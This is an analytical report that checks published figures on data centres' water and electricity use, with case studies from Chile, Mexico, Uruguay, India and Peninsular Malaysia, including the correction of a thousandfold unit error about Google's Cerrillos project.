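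The comparisons with people also need checking. The paper equates 34.3 million litres with the needs of 940 people, at 100 litres each a day. Residents of the Emirates use more than 500 litres a day, so the cluster's use would match that of fewer than 190 residents. The paper also repeats a claim that the 25.5 million litres a 1 MW data centre uses in a year would meet the daily needs of 300,000 people. This compares a year of the data centre's use with one day of theirs. Over a full year, the same water would supply about 820 people.

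Syed and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in the Gulf, where cooling needs desalinated water and desalination needs energy. The loop is weak at this scale. Modern reverse-osmosis plants use roughly 4 kWh per 1,000 litres, so producing the cluster's 34.3 million litres would take about 137,000 kWh, or 1.2% of the electricity the cluster uses. Older thermal desalination plants need several times as much energy.

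The size of the projects is a bigger concern. Stargate UAE, a campus planned in Abu Dhabi, would have up to 5 GW of capacity. If all of that were IT load running at full power, the campus would use 131 billion litres of water a year at the model's rate for evaporative cooling, or about 2 billion at the rate for immersion cooling.

### Why the hottest days matter most to a water utility

Water utilities size their treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest use, which annual totals don't show. That day usually comes in hot weather, when households use the most water and data centres evaporate the most.

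Han and colleagues measure peaks in water demand with a peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. They estimate it at between 3 and 10 for data centres, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's other customers combined. Conventional cooling towers, which run all year, have factors at or below the bottom of the range. The estimate for one in Phoenix, Arizona, is at least 2.2. Hybrid systems have much higher factors because they use water on only a few days. A data centre in Iowa used 4.3 times its average in its peak month, which suggests a daily factor of at least 6.5. The water request for a planned AI site in Wisconsin was 2.6 million litres a day, 30 times its expected average of about 87,000.

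A version of the example facility with a WUE of 1 would withdraw 800 million litres a year, or 2.2 million a day on average. With the Phoenix factor, it would need 4.8 million litres on its hottest day. If a hybrid system cut annual use by 90%, to 80 million litres, but had a peaking factor of 10, the facility would still need 2.2 million litres on its hottest day. The utility would have to keep almost half as much capacity ready for a customer that buys a tenth as much water. If it charged only by volume, it would recover much less of what that capacity costs.

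Han and colleagues estimate that a data centre with a 100 MW IT load and evaporative cooling needs a peak allocation of 1.9 to 9.5 million litres a day, and possibly more than 19 million in hot climates. At full load and a PUE of 1.2, the facility's heat would evaporate only a little over 4 million litres a day. Blowdown and very hot air would add to that, but a request for 19 million would still be largely safety margin. Han and colleagues observe that operators often reserve more water than they expect to use, to allow for extreme heat and future expansion. Even unused, the reservation limits what is available to the rest of the town, because the utility cannot promise the same capacity to anyone else.

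On-site tanks can smooth peaks in water use within a day, but not during a heatwave that lasts for weeks. All of these cases are American. In hotter countries, a hybrid system sprays water for more of the year, up to 40% of it according to Han and colleagues, so its total use is higher but its peaks are closer to its average. Utilities that already ration water in the dry season also have less spare capacity.

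### What dry cooling costs in electricity

Without evaporation, chillers and fans use more electricity to release heat into warm air. Han and colleagues compare two sites that one company runs in Nevada. The site that mostly avoids evaporation has an annual PUE 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the other. The same increase would add 47 million to 75 million kWh a year at the example facility with a PUE of 1.2. Raising that facility's PUE to 1.3 would add 61 million kWh, which is within this range.

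Cooling without evaporation carries a greater electricity penalty in the hottest hours. One technology company says that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campus will cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% at peak summer load. If a 25% saving applied to the whole example facility at full load, the site would draw 120 MW with evaporation and 160 MW without it. Without evaporation, the operator would need a larger grid connection, and the grid would have to supply the extra 40 MW on afternoons when demand for air conditioning is also high. The company wanted water for its towers, so its claim may describe a favourable case. Warm-water cooling of AI chips should also narrow the gap.

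Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, but generating the extra electricity seldom consumes as much water as dry cooling saves on site. Replacing evaporation at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour with dry cooling at 0.05 saves the example facility about 1.07 billion litres a year on site. Generating the extra 61 million kWh would consume as much water only if the grid used more than 17 litres per kilowatt-hour. Coal and gas plants consume far less, and only some ways of counting the water used by hydropower give such a high figure.

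### Water used at power stations

Off-site water use depends on how much water a grid uses per kilowatt-hour, and Masanet shows that estimates of this figure vary widely. Published consumption factors for common types of power plant, excluding hydropower, range from zero to just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Withdrawal factors exceed 200 litres per kilowatt-hour for some river-cooled plants.

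Hydropower is the most difficult case. Water evaporates from the surface of a reservoir, and an analyst must decide how much of that loss to attribute to electricity. The estimate depends mainly on whether the analyst counts all the evaporation or only the amount beyond what the land lost before the dam existed, and whether the analyst assigns all of it to electricity or divides it between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation and flood control. For the United States, different choices give estimates from 4.3 to 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. Among the studies that included off-site water, 85% did not acknowledge hydropower or explain how they had counted its water.

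The difference is large in countries that rely on dams. Hydropower supplies about 21% of Kenya's electricity, according to Syed and colleagues. Using the American factors, which may not suit Kenyan reservoirs, that share alone would add either 0.9 or 17.6 litres of water to every kilowatt-hour. The example facility's off-site water use from hydropower would then be about 0.7 billion or 13 billion litres a year, depending only on which factor is used.

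The best-known recent estimate comes from the United Nations University report that Chua summarises, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, June 2026). The report gives a water footprint of 4.5 trillion litres for the 448 TWh that data centres used in 2025, and 9.3 trillion litres for the 945 TWh expected in 2030. Both figures work out at about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour, a global average for generating electricity. They exclude water that data centres evaporate on their own sites.

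An average of 10 litres is well above what fossil-fuel and nuclear plants consume, so most of it must come from reservoirs and from growing crops for bioenergy. Aczel and colleagues say bioenergy has a water footprint more than 30 times that of coal. Their country figures fit this explanation. Brazil, which depends on hydropower, has a footprint per kilowatt-hour 191% above the global average, while the United States, Australia and Singapore are 43% to 66% below it.

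The result is almost eight times the 1,200 billion litres that the IEA projects data centres could consume in 2030, a figure that covers more than electricity generation. The larger figure is useful for comparing how much water different energy systems tie up. It is a poor measure of how much water an extra data centre takes from a river, because an existing reservoir loses about the same amount to evaporation with or without the data centre. But if rising demand leads a government to build new dams, the evaporation from them is attributable to that demand.

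Press accounts have added to the confusion. Aczel and colleagues compare the 9.3 trillion litres with the minimum annual domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, assuming about 20 litres per person per day.

- The headline of the United Nations' own press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), attributes that water to AI. The report's figure for AI alone is 3.7 trillion litres, enough for about 500 million people.
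- CIBSE Journal's *UN reveals environmental costs of AI infrastructure* says that data centres "will use" the water, without explaining that the estimate is for generating their electricity.
- The Indian newspaper Business Standard changed the subject of the comparison from water to electricity. Raj (2026), in *AI data centres may use power equal to 1.3 bn people*, reports that data centres could use as much electricity as those 1.3 billion people use at home in a year. According to the report, 945 TWh would last them about five and a half years.

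### India's 150 billion litres

Syed and colleagues state that India's 271 data centres consumed roughly 150 billion litres of water in 2024 and that the total will double by 2030. They give no source and do not say whether the 2024 figure includes water used at power stations. They describe it as water that data centres draw from the same basins as farmers, which implies on-site use.

A total of 150 billion litres a year is far too large for the data centres India has. The country had about 1 GW of capacity in 2024, which fits with Knight Frank's count of 586 MW in Mumbai a year later. At full load all year, 1 GW of computing equipment uses 8.76 billion kWh, so 150 billion litres would mean 17 litres per kWh. Evaporating all the heat at a PUE of 1.5 takes about 2.2 litres per kWh. The 271 sites would average less than 4 MW each but use about 550 million litres a year each, nearly as much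 as the 100 MW example facility uses at a WUE of 1. Syed and colleagues use 2.0 litres per kWh for India in their own model. That would give about 18 billion litres for the whole country, even if every site ran at full load and cooled by evaporation.

Adding the water consumed at power stations closes the gap only if the estimate includes hydropower or bioenergy. At a PUE of 1.5, the sites would use 13.1 billion kWh in total. At 5 litres per kilowatt-hour, the top of Masanet's range for other types of plant, generating that electricity would consume 66 billion litres, for a combined total of about 84 billion. At the global average of 10 litres that Aczel and colleagues use, generation would consume 131 billion litres and the combined total would be 149 billion. That closely matches the original figure, but the match may be a coincidence. The original figure could equally include water that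 power stations withdraw and return, or rest on a mistaken estimate of capacity.

The figure of 150 billion litres should not be used to measure how much water Indian data centres take from local supplies until someone publishes its method. A figure of under 20 billion litres evaporated on site in 2024 is much easier to defend.

Syed and colleagues cite an estimate from Mordor Intelligence, a market research firm, that data centres in the Middle East and Africa use 119 billion litres of water a year, rising to 426 billion over five years. Even if the two regions had 2 GW running at full load, twice the capacity that the IEA's figures imply for the Middle East alone, the lower figure would mean 6.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, and on-site cooling could account for less than half of that.

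## When water use harms a place

The example facility's withdrawal of 800 million litres a year adds far more to water stress in a small basin than in a large one. The harm also depends on the source of the water, the season and who else needs the water.

### Source, season and who comes first

Annual averages don't show how large a share of a river a data centre takes in the dry season. Suppose a river carries 100 billion litres a year but only 1 billion in its driest month. A data centre that uses 800 million litres a year takes 0.8% of the annual flow. If it uses 50% more than its monthly average in the driest month, it takes 100 million litres, or 10% of that month's flow.

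An aquifer, a layer of rock or gravel that holds groundwater, responds more slowly. Suppose one lies under 100 square kilometres and a tenth of its volume is water that wells can drain. If existing users already pump as much as rain replaces, an extra 800 million litres a year lowers the water table by an average of 8 centimetres a year, or two metres in 25 years. The drop is larger near the facility's wells. Shallow household wells run dry first, and their owners are often the people least able to pay for deeper ones.

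Mains supply is also limited by the capacity of pipes and treatment plants. If a plant can treat 20 million litres a day and its customers already use 18 million on the hottest day, it cannot also supply the 4.8 million that the facility might need that day, even if its reservoir is full. Using reclaimed water avoids this problem, but it saves fresh water only if nobody was already using the reclaimed water. In dry regions, farmers often irrigate with a city's waste water, so a data centre that evaporates that water leaves less for them.

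The law determines who must cut back in a shortage. Uruguay's constitution has put people's drinking water ahead of other uses since a 2004 referendum. Chile gave human consumption and sanitation priority in a 2022 reform of its water code, but private owners still hold most existing pumping rights and can sell them. Data centres are also harder to cut off than farms, which can leave fields unplanted for a season. Servers need constant cooling, and an operator with only evaporative equipment can save much water only by switching machines off.

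### What an average can prove

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, argues that people on both sides of the debate rely on evidence from the wrong place. A data centre's effects depend on its climate, cooling plant, water source and regulation, so problems in Virginia do not prove that a Brazilian site will cause harm. Data from São Paulo are no better a guide to Ceará, a state in Brazil's semi-arid north-east. By the same reasoning, national averages, efficiency ratings and company statements do not prove that a site is safe.

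Brazil's industry association estimates that about 80% of the country's data centres use closed-loop cooling. The estimate doesn't show how the other 20% are cooled, and a closed loop can still release its heat through an evaporative tower. Meeting an efficiency standard doesn't rule out local harm either. Brazil's Redata tax regime requires a WUE of 0.05 or less, which would allow the example facility about 84,000 litres a day. That is a small amount for a city, but it equals the daily needs of 840 people at 100 litres each, and a village with one set of wells might struggle to provide it. At Pecém, in Ceará, even the higher of two disputed figures implies a WUE of only about 0.012, yet public prosecutors are suing because nearby communities depend on wells.

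Company-wide totals also hide local effects, because water restored to one river basin does not replenish an aquifer in another. Google, for example, reports that its water projects replenished about 7.7 billion gallons (29 billion litres) in 2025, roughly 78% of its freshwater consumption.

Researchers who think the public overestimates data centres' water use still agree that location matters. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy and water use of computing, told WIRED that each site needs its own assessment, based on the design of the facility. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, sees no nationwide water crisis in the United States in the near term but expects big problems where AI data centres are built in basins that are already water-stressed.

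The argument against generalising has limits. The heat a facility produces caps the water it can evaporate anywhere, which is enough to reject some claims without local data. The argument also leaves open who should bear the burden of proof when local data are missing, which is common because companies often keep them confidential. Missing data favour the developer if residents must prove harm, but can stop the project if the developer must show that serious harm is unlikely. A court in Santiago faced this question over a Google data centre.

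### Cerrillos: the permit, the campaign and the ruling

Cerrillos is a suburb of about 88,000 people in south-west Santiago. In July 2019 Chile's environmental assessment service began reviewing a Google subsidiary's plan for two data-centre buildings there, with cooling towers and three on-site wells. The company had filed an environmental impact declaration, which is a shorter procedure than a full study and is meant for projects that developers say will cause no significant harm. In August residents asked for a public consultation, and the service rejected the request as late.

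Central Chile had been in drought since 2010. The site lay above the Santiago Central aquifer, where the national water authority had restricted new pumping rights in 2005. In November 2019, while the project was under review, the authority banned new rights there altogether because existing commitments exceeded what the aquifer could sustain. Google's subsidiary did not need new rights because it already held four old ones from elsewhere in the aquifer, which the authority had let it move to the site in April 2019.

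Moving an old water right does not increase pumping if the previous owner was using it. If the right was unused, moving it increases pumping from an aquifer that has no water to spare. The water authority asked the company twice whether the rights were in use, and both times the company replied only that they were registered and transferred.

On 31 January 2020 the authority objected to the project. It would not rule out that a 60-centimetre fall in the water table would be a significant impact, and it found that the company had not shown that a full study was unnecessary. The assessment service asked it to clarify. A week later the authority replied in *ORD. N° 158* (Dirección General de Aguas, 2020) that the data centre would change nothing. Owners in Chile must pay a fee on water rights they leave idle, and the authority had found no such payments on these rights since 2007, so it inferred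 that the owners had been pumping all along.

In the same letter, the authority acknowledged that the analysis lacked field data to confirm this. It also called the company's groundwater information deficient and expected the new wells to lower the water level in other people's nearby wells. It therefore required monthly monitoring and immediate corrective action if levels fell further than the company's model predicted. Regional officials approved the project on 24 February 2020.

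Residents, including members of the water group MOSACAT, fought the permit, and in late 2020 the municipality and 14 residents took the case to court. In February 2022 Google's subsidiary proposed to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers and stop using the wells. The municipality and 13 of the residents then dropped their claims, according to the climate lawsuit database Climate Case Chart, but one resident continued the case.

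On 26 February 2024, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental partly annulled the permit and suspended the rest (*Sentencia R 271 2020 Acum. R N° 270 2020*, 2024). The judges found the water authority's position contradictory. It had earlier insisted that developers with water rights must still assess the effects, but then relied on fee records for the rights to conclude that there were no effects. The judges also took the authority's tentative wording and the strict monitoring it demanded as signs of uncertainty.

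The judges held that officials must assess such a vulnerable aquifer in the worst plausible conditions, including the effects of climate change, and sent the water assessment back to be redone. In Chile, a developer using the shorter procedure must rule out damage to the aquifer. The judges found that the assessment could not do this, though they did not find that the data centre would cause damage.

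In September 2024 Google announced that it would redesign its $200 million data centre project in Chile from scratch (Reuters, *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one*, 2024). It told the environmental authority that it would abandon the 2020 permit and apply again with air cooling, according to heise online's *Potential environmental impact*.

Google proposed giving up its cooling towers two years before the ruling, while the campaign and the lawsuit were under way. The campaign may well have caused the change, and Tania Rodríguez of MOSACAT claims it as a victory. Press accounts often suggest that the ruling forced the change, but the ruling's effect was on the permit.

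### The figures in circulation

Journalists and campaigners have quoted at least three figures for the water the Cerrillos project would use.

| Figure | Litres a year, if constant | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 228 litres per second | 7.2 billion | All the pumping rights moved to the site |
| 169 litres per second | 5.3 billion | The maximum rate in the company's groundwater model |
| 7.6 million litres a day | 2.8 billion | Unclear; some press reports give it |

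According to the water authority's letter of February 2020, the company held rights to 228 litres per second and planned to use 169. AFP's *Drought forces Big Tech to rethink thirsty LatAm data centers* (2024) puts the project's expected consumption at seven billion litres a year, which treats the entire right as planned use.

The figure of 7.6 million litres a day appears in Mendoza (2024), in *Chile puts brakes on Google data center over environmental concerns*, and heise online attributes it to the court. The judges' analysis of the aquifer does not include it and instead cites 169 litres per second, or 14.6 million litres a day. The lower figure may have been confused with one from Uruguay, where the government disclosed the same amount, two million gallons a day, for another Google project. It could also be an estimate of average use, since it is about half the maximum rate.

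None of these is a forecast of annual use. Even 169 litres per second is a peak rate, and a constant flow at that rate looks implausible. Over a year, it would be more than a quarter of the 19.8 billion litres that Google's more than 20 data centres together consumed in 2022, according to company data cited by Context. It would also be about 40% more than the amount used in 2024 by the Iowa site, which used the most water of any Google data centre that year.

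The project's budget suggests the same. At $6 a watt, about the lowest construction cost in the index quoted earlier, $200 million would buy about 33 MW of capacity. A site of that size with a PUE of 1.2, running at full power and removing all its heat by evaporation, would take in about 1 billion litres a year, even if the operator drained the cooling water when it was only twice as salty as the supply. Either Google planned to spend far more than $200 million in later phases, or the 169 litres per second included a very large margin.

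### A thousandfold error and its correction

The best-known claim about Cerrillos comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). MOSACAT's members had found in Google's 347-page filing that the data centre could use 169 litres of water per second. Hao multiplied this by the number of seconds in a year to get 5,329,584,000 litres. A Chilean colleague had obtained the residents' 2019 consumption from the municipal water utility, which gave a figure of 5,097,946, labelled as litres. Hao divided the first figure by the second and wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos.

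Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that the utility's number would leave each resident with about 0.2 litres a day, a tenth of the minimum a person needs to drink. The utility had given the number in cubic metres (1,000 litres each) but labelled it as litres. Hao had suspected this before publication and had asked a colleague to check with the utility, which never answered. Other journalists and organisations in Chile then vouched for the number.

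Hao (2025) published a correction that December. The corrected figure for residents' water use is 5,097,946,720 litres, or about 159 litres per person per day, which reduces the data centre's potential use from 1,045 times theirs to 1.045 times. Hao now writes that the data centre could use more water than all the residents of Cerrillos. Hao also changed a sentence on global AI demand that had described a projected withdrawal of 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons as consumption. In the underlying study, projected consumption was about a tenth of that.

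The 169 litres per second was still disputed after the units were corrected. Masley treats it as a legal limit that a working data centre would rarely approach. A Google site in The Dalles, Oregon, with a similar daily maximum, used 275 million gallons in a year, about a fifth of its allowance. Masley therefore expects the Cerrillos site to use about a million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day. That is 1.4 billion litres a year, though Masley's article gives 1.77 billion. This use would add 2.6% to the demand on a municipal system that serves about 650,000 people.

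Hao declines to apply any discount because scientists do not agree on how large it should be for an unbuilt data centre, and because operators can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the permitted water use of three existing data centres by 48%, citing rising temperatures.

Hao and Masley are answering different questions. A regulator deciding whether an aquifer can support a project should assess the most water the company is allowed to pump, as the Chilean judges required, and "could use" fairly describes that amount. A reader who wants to know how the building would probably have affected the water supply needs an estimate of normal use. That estimate can be given as a range, which is more informative than using the full permitted amount.

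Masley's comparison with Oregon is a reasonable start, but its climate check is weak. It compares 88°F in the hottest month at The Dalles with 71°F in Cerrillos, but the first figure appears to be an average afternoon high and the second an average over day and night. Summer afternoons in Santiago reach about 86°F. Google's existing site at Quilicura, across the city, is a closer match and uses 25% to 30% of its pumping right. Applying that share to 169 litres per second gives 1.3 billion to 1.6 billion litres a year. Together with the estimate from the budget, this gives a plausible range of about 1 billion to 1.6 billion litres, equal to the household use of 18,000 to 27,000 people in Cerrillos.

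Both sides also compared the project with the wrong supply. The company planned to pump untreated groundwater from its own wells, and said it might need a plant to remove minerals from the water. Hao's book described the water as coming from the public system, and Masley measured it against that system's sales. The useful comparison is with how much water refills the Santiago Central aquifer and how much others already pump from it. The judges had evidence that others were already pumping too much.

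### Quilicura and its wetland

Google opened its first Latin American data centre in 2015 in Quilicura, a district of some 275,000 people on the northern edge of Santiago. The company has the right to pump 50 litres per second there, or 1.58 billion litres a year, but its reported consumption is much lower. BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023* (2024) cites the company's sustainability report for a figure of 105 million gallons (about 397 million litres) in 2023, up from 104 million gallons in 2022. Gadget Review's *Chile's AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry* gives 461 million litres for 2024, which would be a 16% rise in a year and is consistent with Google's reported series.

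AFP puts the site's use at about one billion litres a year. Google reports that the site consumed 397 million litres in 2023, and its intake is higher because consumption counts only the water that evaporates. But if the site took in a billion litres, the operator would be draining its cooling water when it was only 1.7 times as salty as the supply, which is unusually wasteful. If the site evaporated 70% to 90% of its intake, as American sites do, it would have taken in between 440 million and 570 million litres in 2023.

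Quilicura also has one of central Chile's largest wetlands, 468 hectares of partly protected marsh. Rodrigo Vallejos, a law student and local campaigner, noticed it drying up and described the change to the *Guardian*. Blue Community's *Wetland but no Water* excerpts the *Guardian* article. Gadget Review blames data centres in its headline.

The 461 million litres of water Google reportedly consumed in 2024 would cover the wetland to a depth of about 10 centimetres, which is a noticeable amount for a marsh. Santiago normally gets about 300 millimetres of rain a year, so a drought that cuts rainfall by a third also deprives the wetland of about 10 centimetres of water. Drought also reduces the water that reaches the wetland from the land draining towards it, an area many times larger. Only part of the water lost to pumping comes from any one marsh, because a well draws on a wide stretch of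 aquifer. On these rough numbers, drought has probably done more harm than Google.

The district also has other water users. LatinAmerican Post counts at least five operating data centres there and two more on the way. One of them, opened by the Chilean company Sonda in 2012, uses about 640,000 litres a day, or 234 million a year, and sends the water on to a golf club. There is other industry in the district too, and the growing city has paved over ground that used to absorb rain. The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental cites research that attributes the long fall in central Chile's groundwater to both reduced recharge and heavy pumping.

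Hydrologists cannot separate these causes by their dates, because the drought began five years before Google's site opened and continued throughout its operation. To attribute part of the drying to the data centres, they would need water levels in the marsh and nearby wells from before 2015, monthly pumping records from every large user, and evidence that the wells and the marsh share the same groundwater. It is also unclear whether the site uses its own wells. AFP describes water flowing from the ground to the data centre, but BNamericas calls the water potable, which could mean that Google buys it from the mains. If so, the pumping happens at the utility's sources, which may be far from the marsh.

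Google takes a steady and growing volume of water in a district short of it, and has the legal right to take about three times as much. If it pumps from the groundwater that feeds the marsh, it has contributed to the drying, but nobody has shown by how much.

National forecasts for Chile are even further apart. Chile's science minister told AFP in 2024 that the water consumption of the country's planned data centres would be "practically zero". Gadget Review gives a projection of 31.8 billion litres by 2030. Evaporating that much on site, at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, would take nearly 29 of the example facilities. The projection therefore probably includes water used at power stations, or assumes far more construction than the roughly 50 data centres that the government then hoped for. The minister's forecast covers new air-cooled sites and leaves out older ones such as Quilicura, where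 replacing the cooling system is difficult because the servers never stop.

### Querétaro: new users on an overdrawn aquifer

The water shortage in the Mexican state of Querétaro predates its largest data centres. The state is prone to drought, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies planning to invest billions of dollars there, including $5 billion from Amazon (Graham, 2024). Much of the state's industry depends on the aquifer of the San Juan del Río valley. Ceccam, a Mexican research centre that campaigns for small farmers, reports that users take 56.8 billion litres more from the aquifer each year than rain replaces.

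The example facility's withdrawal of 800 million litres would be 1.4% of that deficit. Data centres did not create the shortage, and banning them would not end it. But because the aquifer is already overdrawn, each litre a new user pumps deepens the deficit unless an existing user pumps a litre less. As in Cerrillos, it therefore matters whether the rights that the new user takes over were in use.

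One advantage of Querétaro is that its capital lies about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is cool enough for much of the year to chill servers without evaporating water. But the hottest weeks come in April and May, at the end of the dry season, so a hybrid cooling system that needs water only on hot days will use it when the region has the least.

### Uruguay: a dispute over water not yet used

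Google planned its second Latin American data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo. The environment ministry kept the project's water figures confidential. Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, sued to obtain them, relying on the water clause in Uruguay's constitution, and won in March 2023. According to Hao's book, as quoted by Masley, the ministry then revealed that the site would take two million gallons a day from the drinking-water supply, the amount 55,000 people use. That is 7.6 million litres a day, or 2.8 billion a year, close to AFP's figure of 2.7 billion.

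Within months, drought had almost emptied the reservoir that supplies Montevideo. The state water company mixed what remained with brackish water from the Río de la Plata estuary, and tap water across the city turned salty. Thousands of people protested, and Google's planned data centre became one of their targets, along with the plantations and export farms that use far more of the country's water. The data centre had not been built, so it had no part in the shortage. The protesters objected to the government's plan to promise drinking water to another large customer while existing customers were running out.

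Masley estimates that the data centre would have used about 0.3% of the city's supply, assuming that, as in Oregon, the site would take only about a fifth of its stated maximum. That maximum, two million gallons a day, would be 1.5% of the roughly 500 million litres a day the system delivers. In a normal year either share is small, and the utility loses far more to leaks. But in the winter of 2023 the utility had no fresh water in reserve, so it would have had to make up for whatever the data centre took by adding more brackish water or cutting supply to other customers.

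Masley's figure is a percentage of annual supply, which cannot reflect that difference, so it does not settle whether the project was acceptable. It does show that halting the data centre would not have ended Montevideo's shortage, which was many times larger than the amount of water Google had requested.

Near the end of 2023, Google switched the design to air cooling, which uses no water, and cut the project to a third of its planned size. AFP reports that the company chose air cooling although it costs more.

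## What data centres do to electricity grids, prices and emissions

Google's switch to air cooling in Uruguay adds to the site's demand for electricity. The extra demand does little harm to the climate, because dams, wind farms and wood-burning plants generate nearly all the country's power. In Johor or Mumbai, the same change would lead power plants to burn more coal and gas.

### What a large, constant load needs from a grid

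Power stations must match demand at every moment, so a utility plans for the most power a new customer might draw as well as for its annual use. With a PUE of 1.4, about the world average, the 100 MW example facility uses 858 million kWh a year, or 98 MW on average. With every server at full power it draws 140 MW, and the utility must be able to deliver that on the hottest evening of the year. A country that aims for a 30% reserve margin needs 182 MW of power stations for this one customer.

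Household demand peaks in the evening and drops overnight, whereas a data centre draws almost as much power at night as during the day. Where power stations stand idle at night, this constant load spreads their fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. But solar panels produce nothing for about half of each day, so other plants or batteries must supply the data centre during those hours.

A large data-centre campus also usually needs its own substation and two separate high-voltage lines, so that it keeps its supply if one line fails. Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), which runs the grid in Peninsular Malaysia, plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on upgrades, but major projects typically take five to ten years. These figures come from Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), which reports a forecast by the research firm BMI. BMI thinks grid connections could limit growth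 in the main data-centre areas more than a shortage of power stations would.

Operators also keep some generation in reserve in case a large plant or customer drops off the grid. Many data centres can disconnect at once, because their equipment switches to batteries when the voltage dips. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected within seconds of a fault on a power line. The eastern United States grid absorbed the loss, which was equal to about 60% of Kenya's peak demand of roughly 2,400 MW.

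### Calculating the carbon dioxide

Grid carbon intensity is the number of grams of carbon dioxide emitted for each kilowatt-hour of electricity supplied. A data centre's annual emissions from electricity are:

Emissions = IT energy × PUE × grid carbon intensity

The example facility's computers use 613 million kWh a year. At a PUE of 1.4 and India's grid emissions of 670 grams per kWh, its electricity would produce 613 million × 1.4 × 0.670 kg of emissions a year, or about 575,000 tonnes. At Kenya's 95 grams per kWh, the total would be about 82,000 tonnes.

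Using the same formula, Syed and colleagues calculated that the 1,024-chip cluster from their water model uses about 20.6 million kWh a year at a PUE of 1.8. The table also includes the example facility at a PUE of 1.4.

| Grid | Grams per kWh | 1,024-chip cluster, tonnes a year | Example facility, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 696 | 14,330 | 598,000 |
| India | 670 | 13,795 | 575,000 |
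| United Arab Emirates | 467.5 | 9,624 | 401,000 |
| Kenya | 95 | 1,964 | 82,000 |
| Oregon, hydropower | 80 | 1,647 | 69,000 |
| Sweden | 20 | 412 | 17,000 |

The Oregon and Swedish rows apply to governments that rent computing abroad instead of building at home. Running the Bangladeshi work in Sweden would cut its emissions by a factor of 35. The real gap could be larger, because the model uses a PUE of 1.8 for both countries, although cooling is easier in Sweden. At a PUE of 1.2, the Swedish cluster would emit about 275 tonnes. The totals exclude emissions from making the chips, which are the same wherever the chips run.

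A government that must keep its records at home cannot use cheap, clean computing abroad, and Syed and colleagues accept that carbon emissions do not settle the question of sovereignty. They also suggest that Indian data centres on the coasts of Tamil Nadu and Gujarat could lower their emissions to about 450 grams if they were built near offshore wind and solar farms. That saving is doubtful because India has a single national grid, which shares a solar farm's output among all its customers, and has not yet built an offshore wind farm.

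A grid's average emissions intensity can be a poor guide to the emissions a new customer adds. Sweden exports a lot of clean electricity, so if a data centre there uses some of it, neighbouring countries receive less and may burn more gas or coal. The difference can also be large in Malaysia. In April 2026 coal supplied about 51% of the peninsula's electricity and gas about 43%. At typical rates of 950 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and 400 for gas, the average was about 660 grams, which gives the example facility emissions of 565,000 tonnes a year. The facility would add about 340,000 tonnes if gas plants supplied all of its power, and more than 800,000 if it kept open a coal plant that would otherwise close.

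### How much of Peninsular Malaysia's power goes to data centres

Peninsular Malaysia, which includes Johor's data centres, accounts for about 80% of the country's electricity demand. Data centres took 3% of the peninsula's demand in the first nine months of 2025, three times their share a year earlier, according to *Malaysia data centres* (2026) by TransitionZero, an energy-modelling group. Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia's utility demand* reports that their load rose from 485 MW in March 2025 to 1,054 MW in March 2026.

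Estimates of data centres' present and future share of electricity demand vary widely. AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026) reports figures that the Energy Commission, Malaysia's regulator, gave to reporters in September. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reports the energy ministry's forecast, and Greentech Lead's *Can Southeast Asia's data centre boom align with renewable energy goals?* includes a projection by the think tank Ember.

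| Share of electricity | Period | Origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Average for 2026 up to September | Energy Commission | AsiaOne |
| 9.3% | Second week of August 2026 | Energy Commission | AsiaOne |
| 11% | 2027 | Energy ministry | The Straits Times |
| About 30%, whole country | 2030 | Ember | Greentech Lead |
| 18%, Johor only | 2031 | BMI | Xinhua |
| Up to 31% | 2035 | Energy Commission | AsiaOne |
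| 21% | 2050 | Energy ministry | The Straits Times |

Ember's projection is the least plausible. It estimates that Malaysian data centres used 9 TWh in 2024 and will use 68 TWh in 2030, but TNB's figures imply a share of about 1% in 2024, or under 2 TWh. To use 68 TWh in a year, data centres would have to draw 7.8 GW around the clock, more than the 7.1 GW total of the 49 supply agreements TNB had signed by September 2025. Those customers use much less than they have reserved. TNB had completed connections for 3.8 GW by then, but the load six months later was about 1 GW.

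The Straits Times headline is also wrong. The ministry projects that demand will rise from 22.5 GW in 2027 to 49.8 GW in 2050, and that data centres' share of it will rise from 11% to 21%. Data centres would then add about 8 GW of the 27 GW increase, and other customers would add more than two-thirds.

Hot weather makes cooling systems work harder, and the Energy Commission's chief executive blamed it for the August record, but it can explain only part of the rise. At a PUE of 1.4, cooling and other overheads use 0.4 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of computing, so they would have had to more than double to lift the share from 7% to 9.3% on their own. Newly installed servers must account for most of the rise. The heat also strained supply by leaving hydroelectric reservoirs very low.

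### More gas now, and a choice when the coal plants close

TransitionZero modelled the peninsula's power system to 2040, assuming that other demand grows by only 1% a year and that data centres add 43 TWh by 2030, equal to 7 GW running at 70% of capacity. In the model, existing plants can meet demand until 2029 with little new construction, but they have to generate much more. Gas plants go from 38% of their maximum annual output in 2025 to 66% in 2029, and coal plants run close to their limit of 80%. Solar capacity nearly triples to 9.5 GW but supplies only 7% of the electricity, while fossil fuels supply 88% to 92%.

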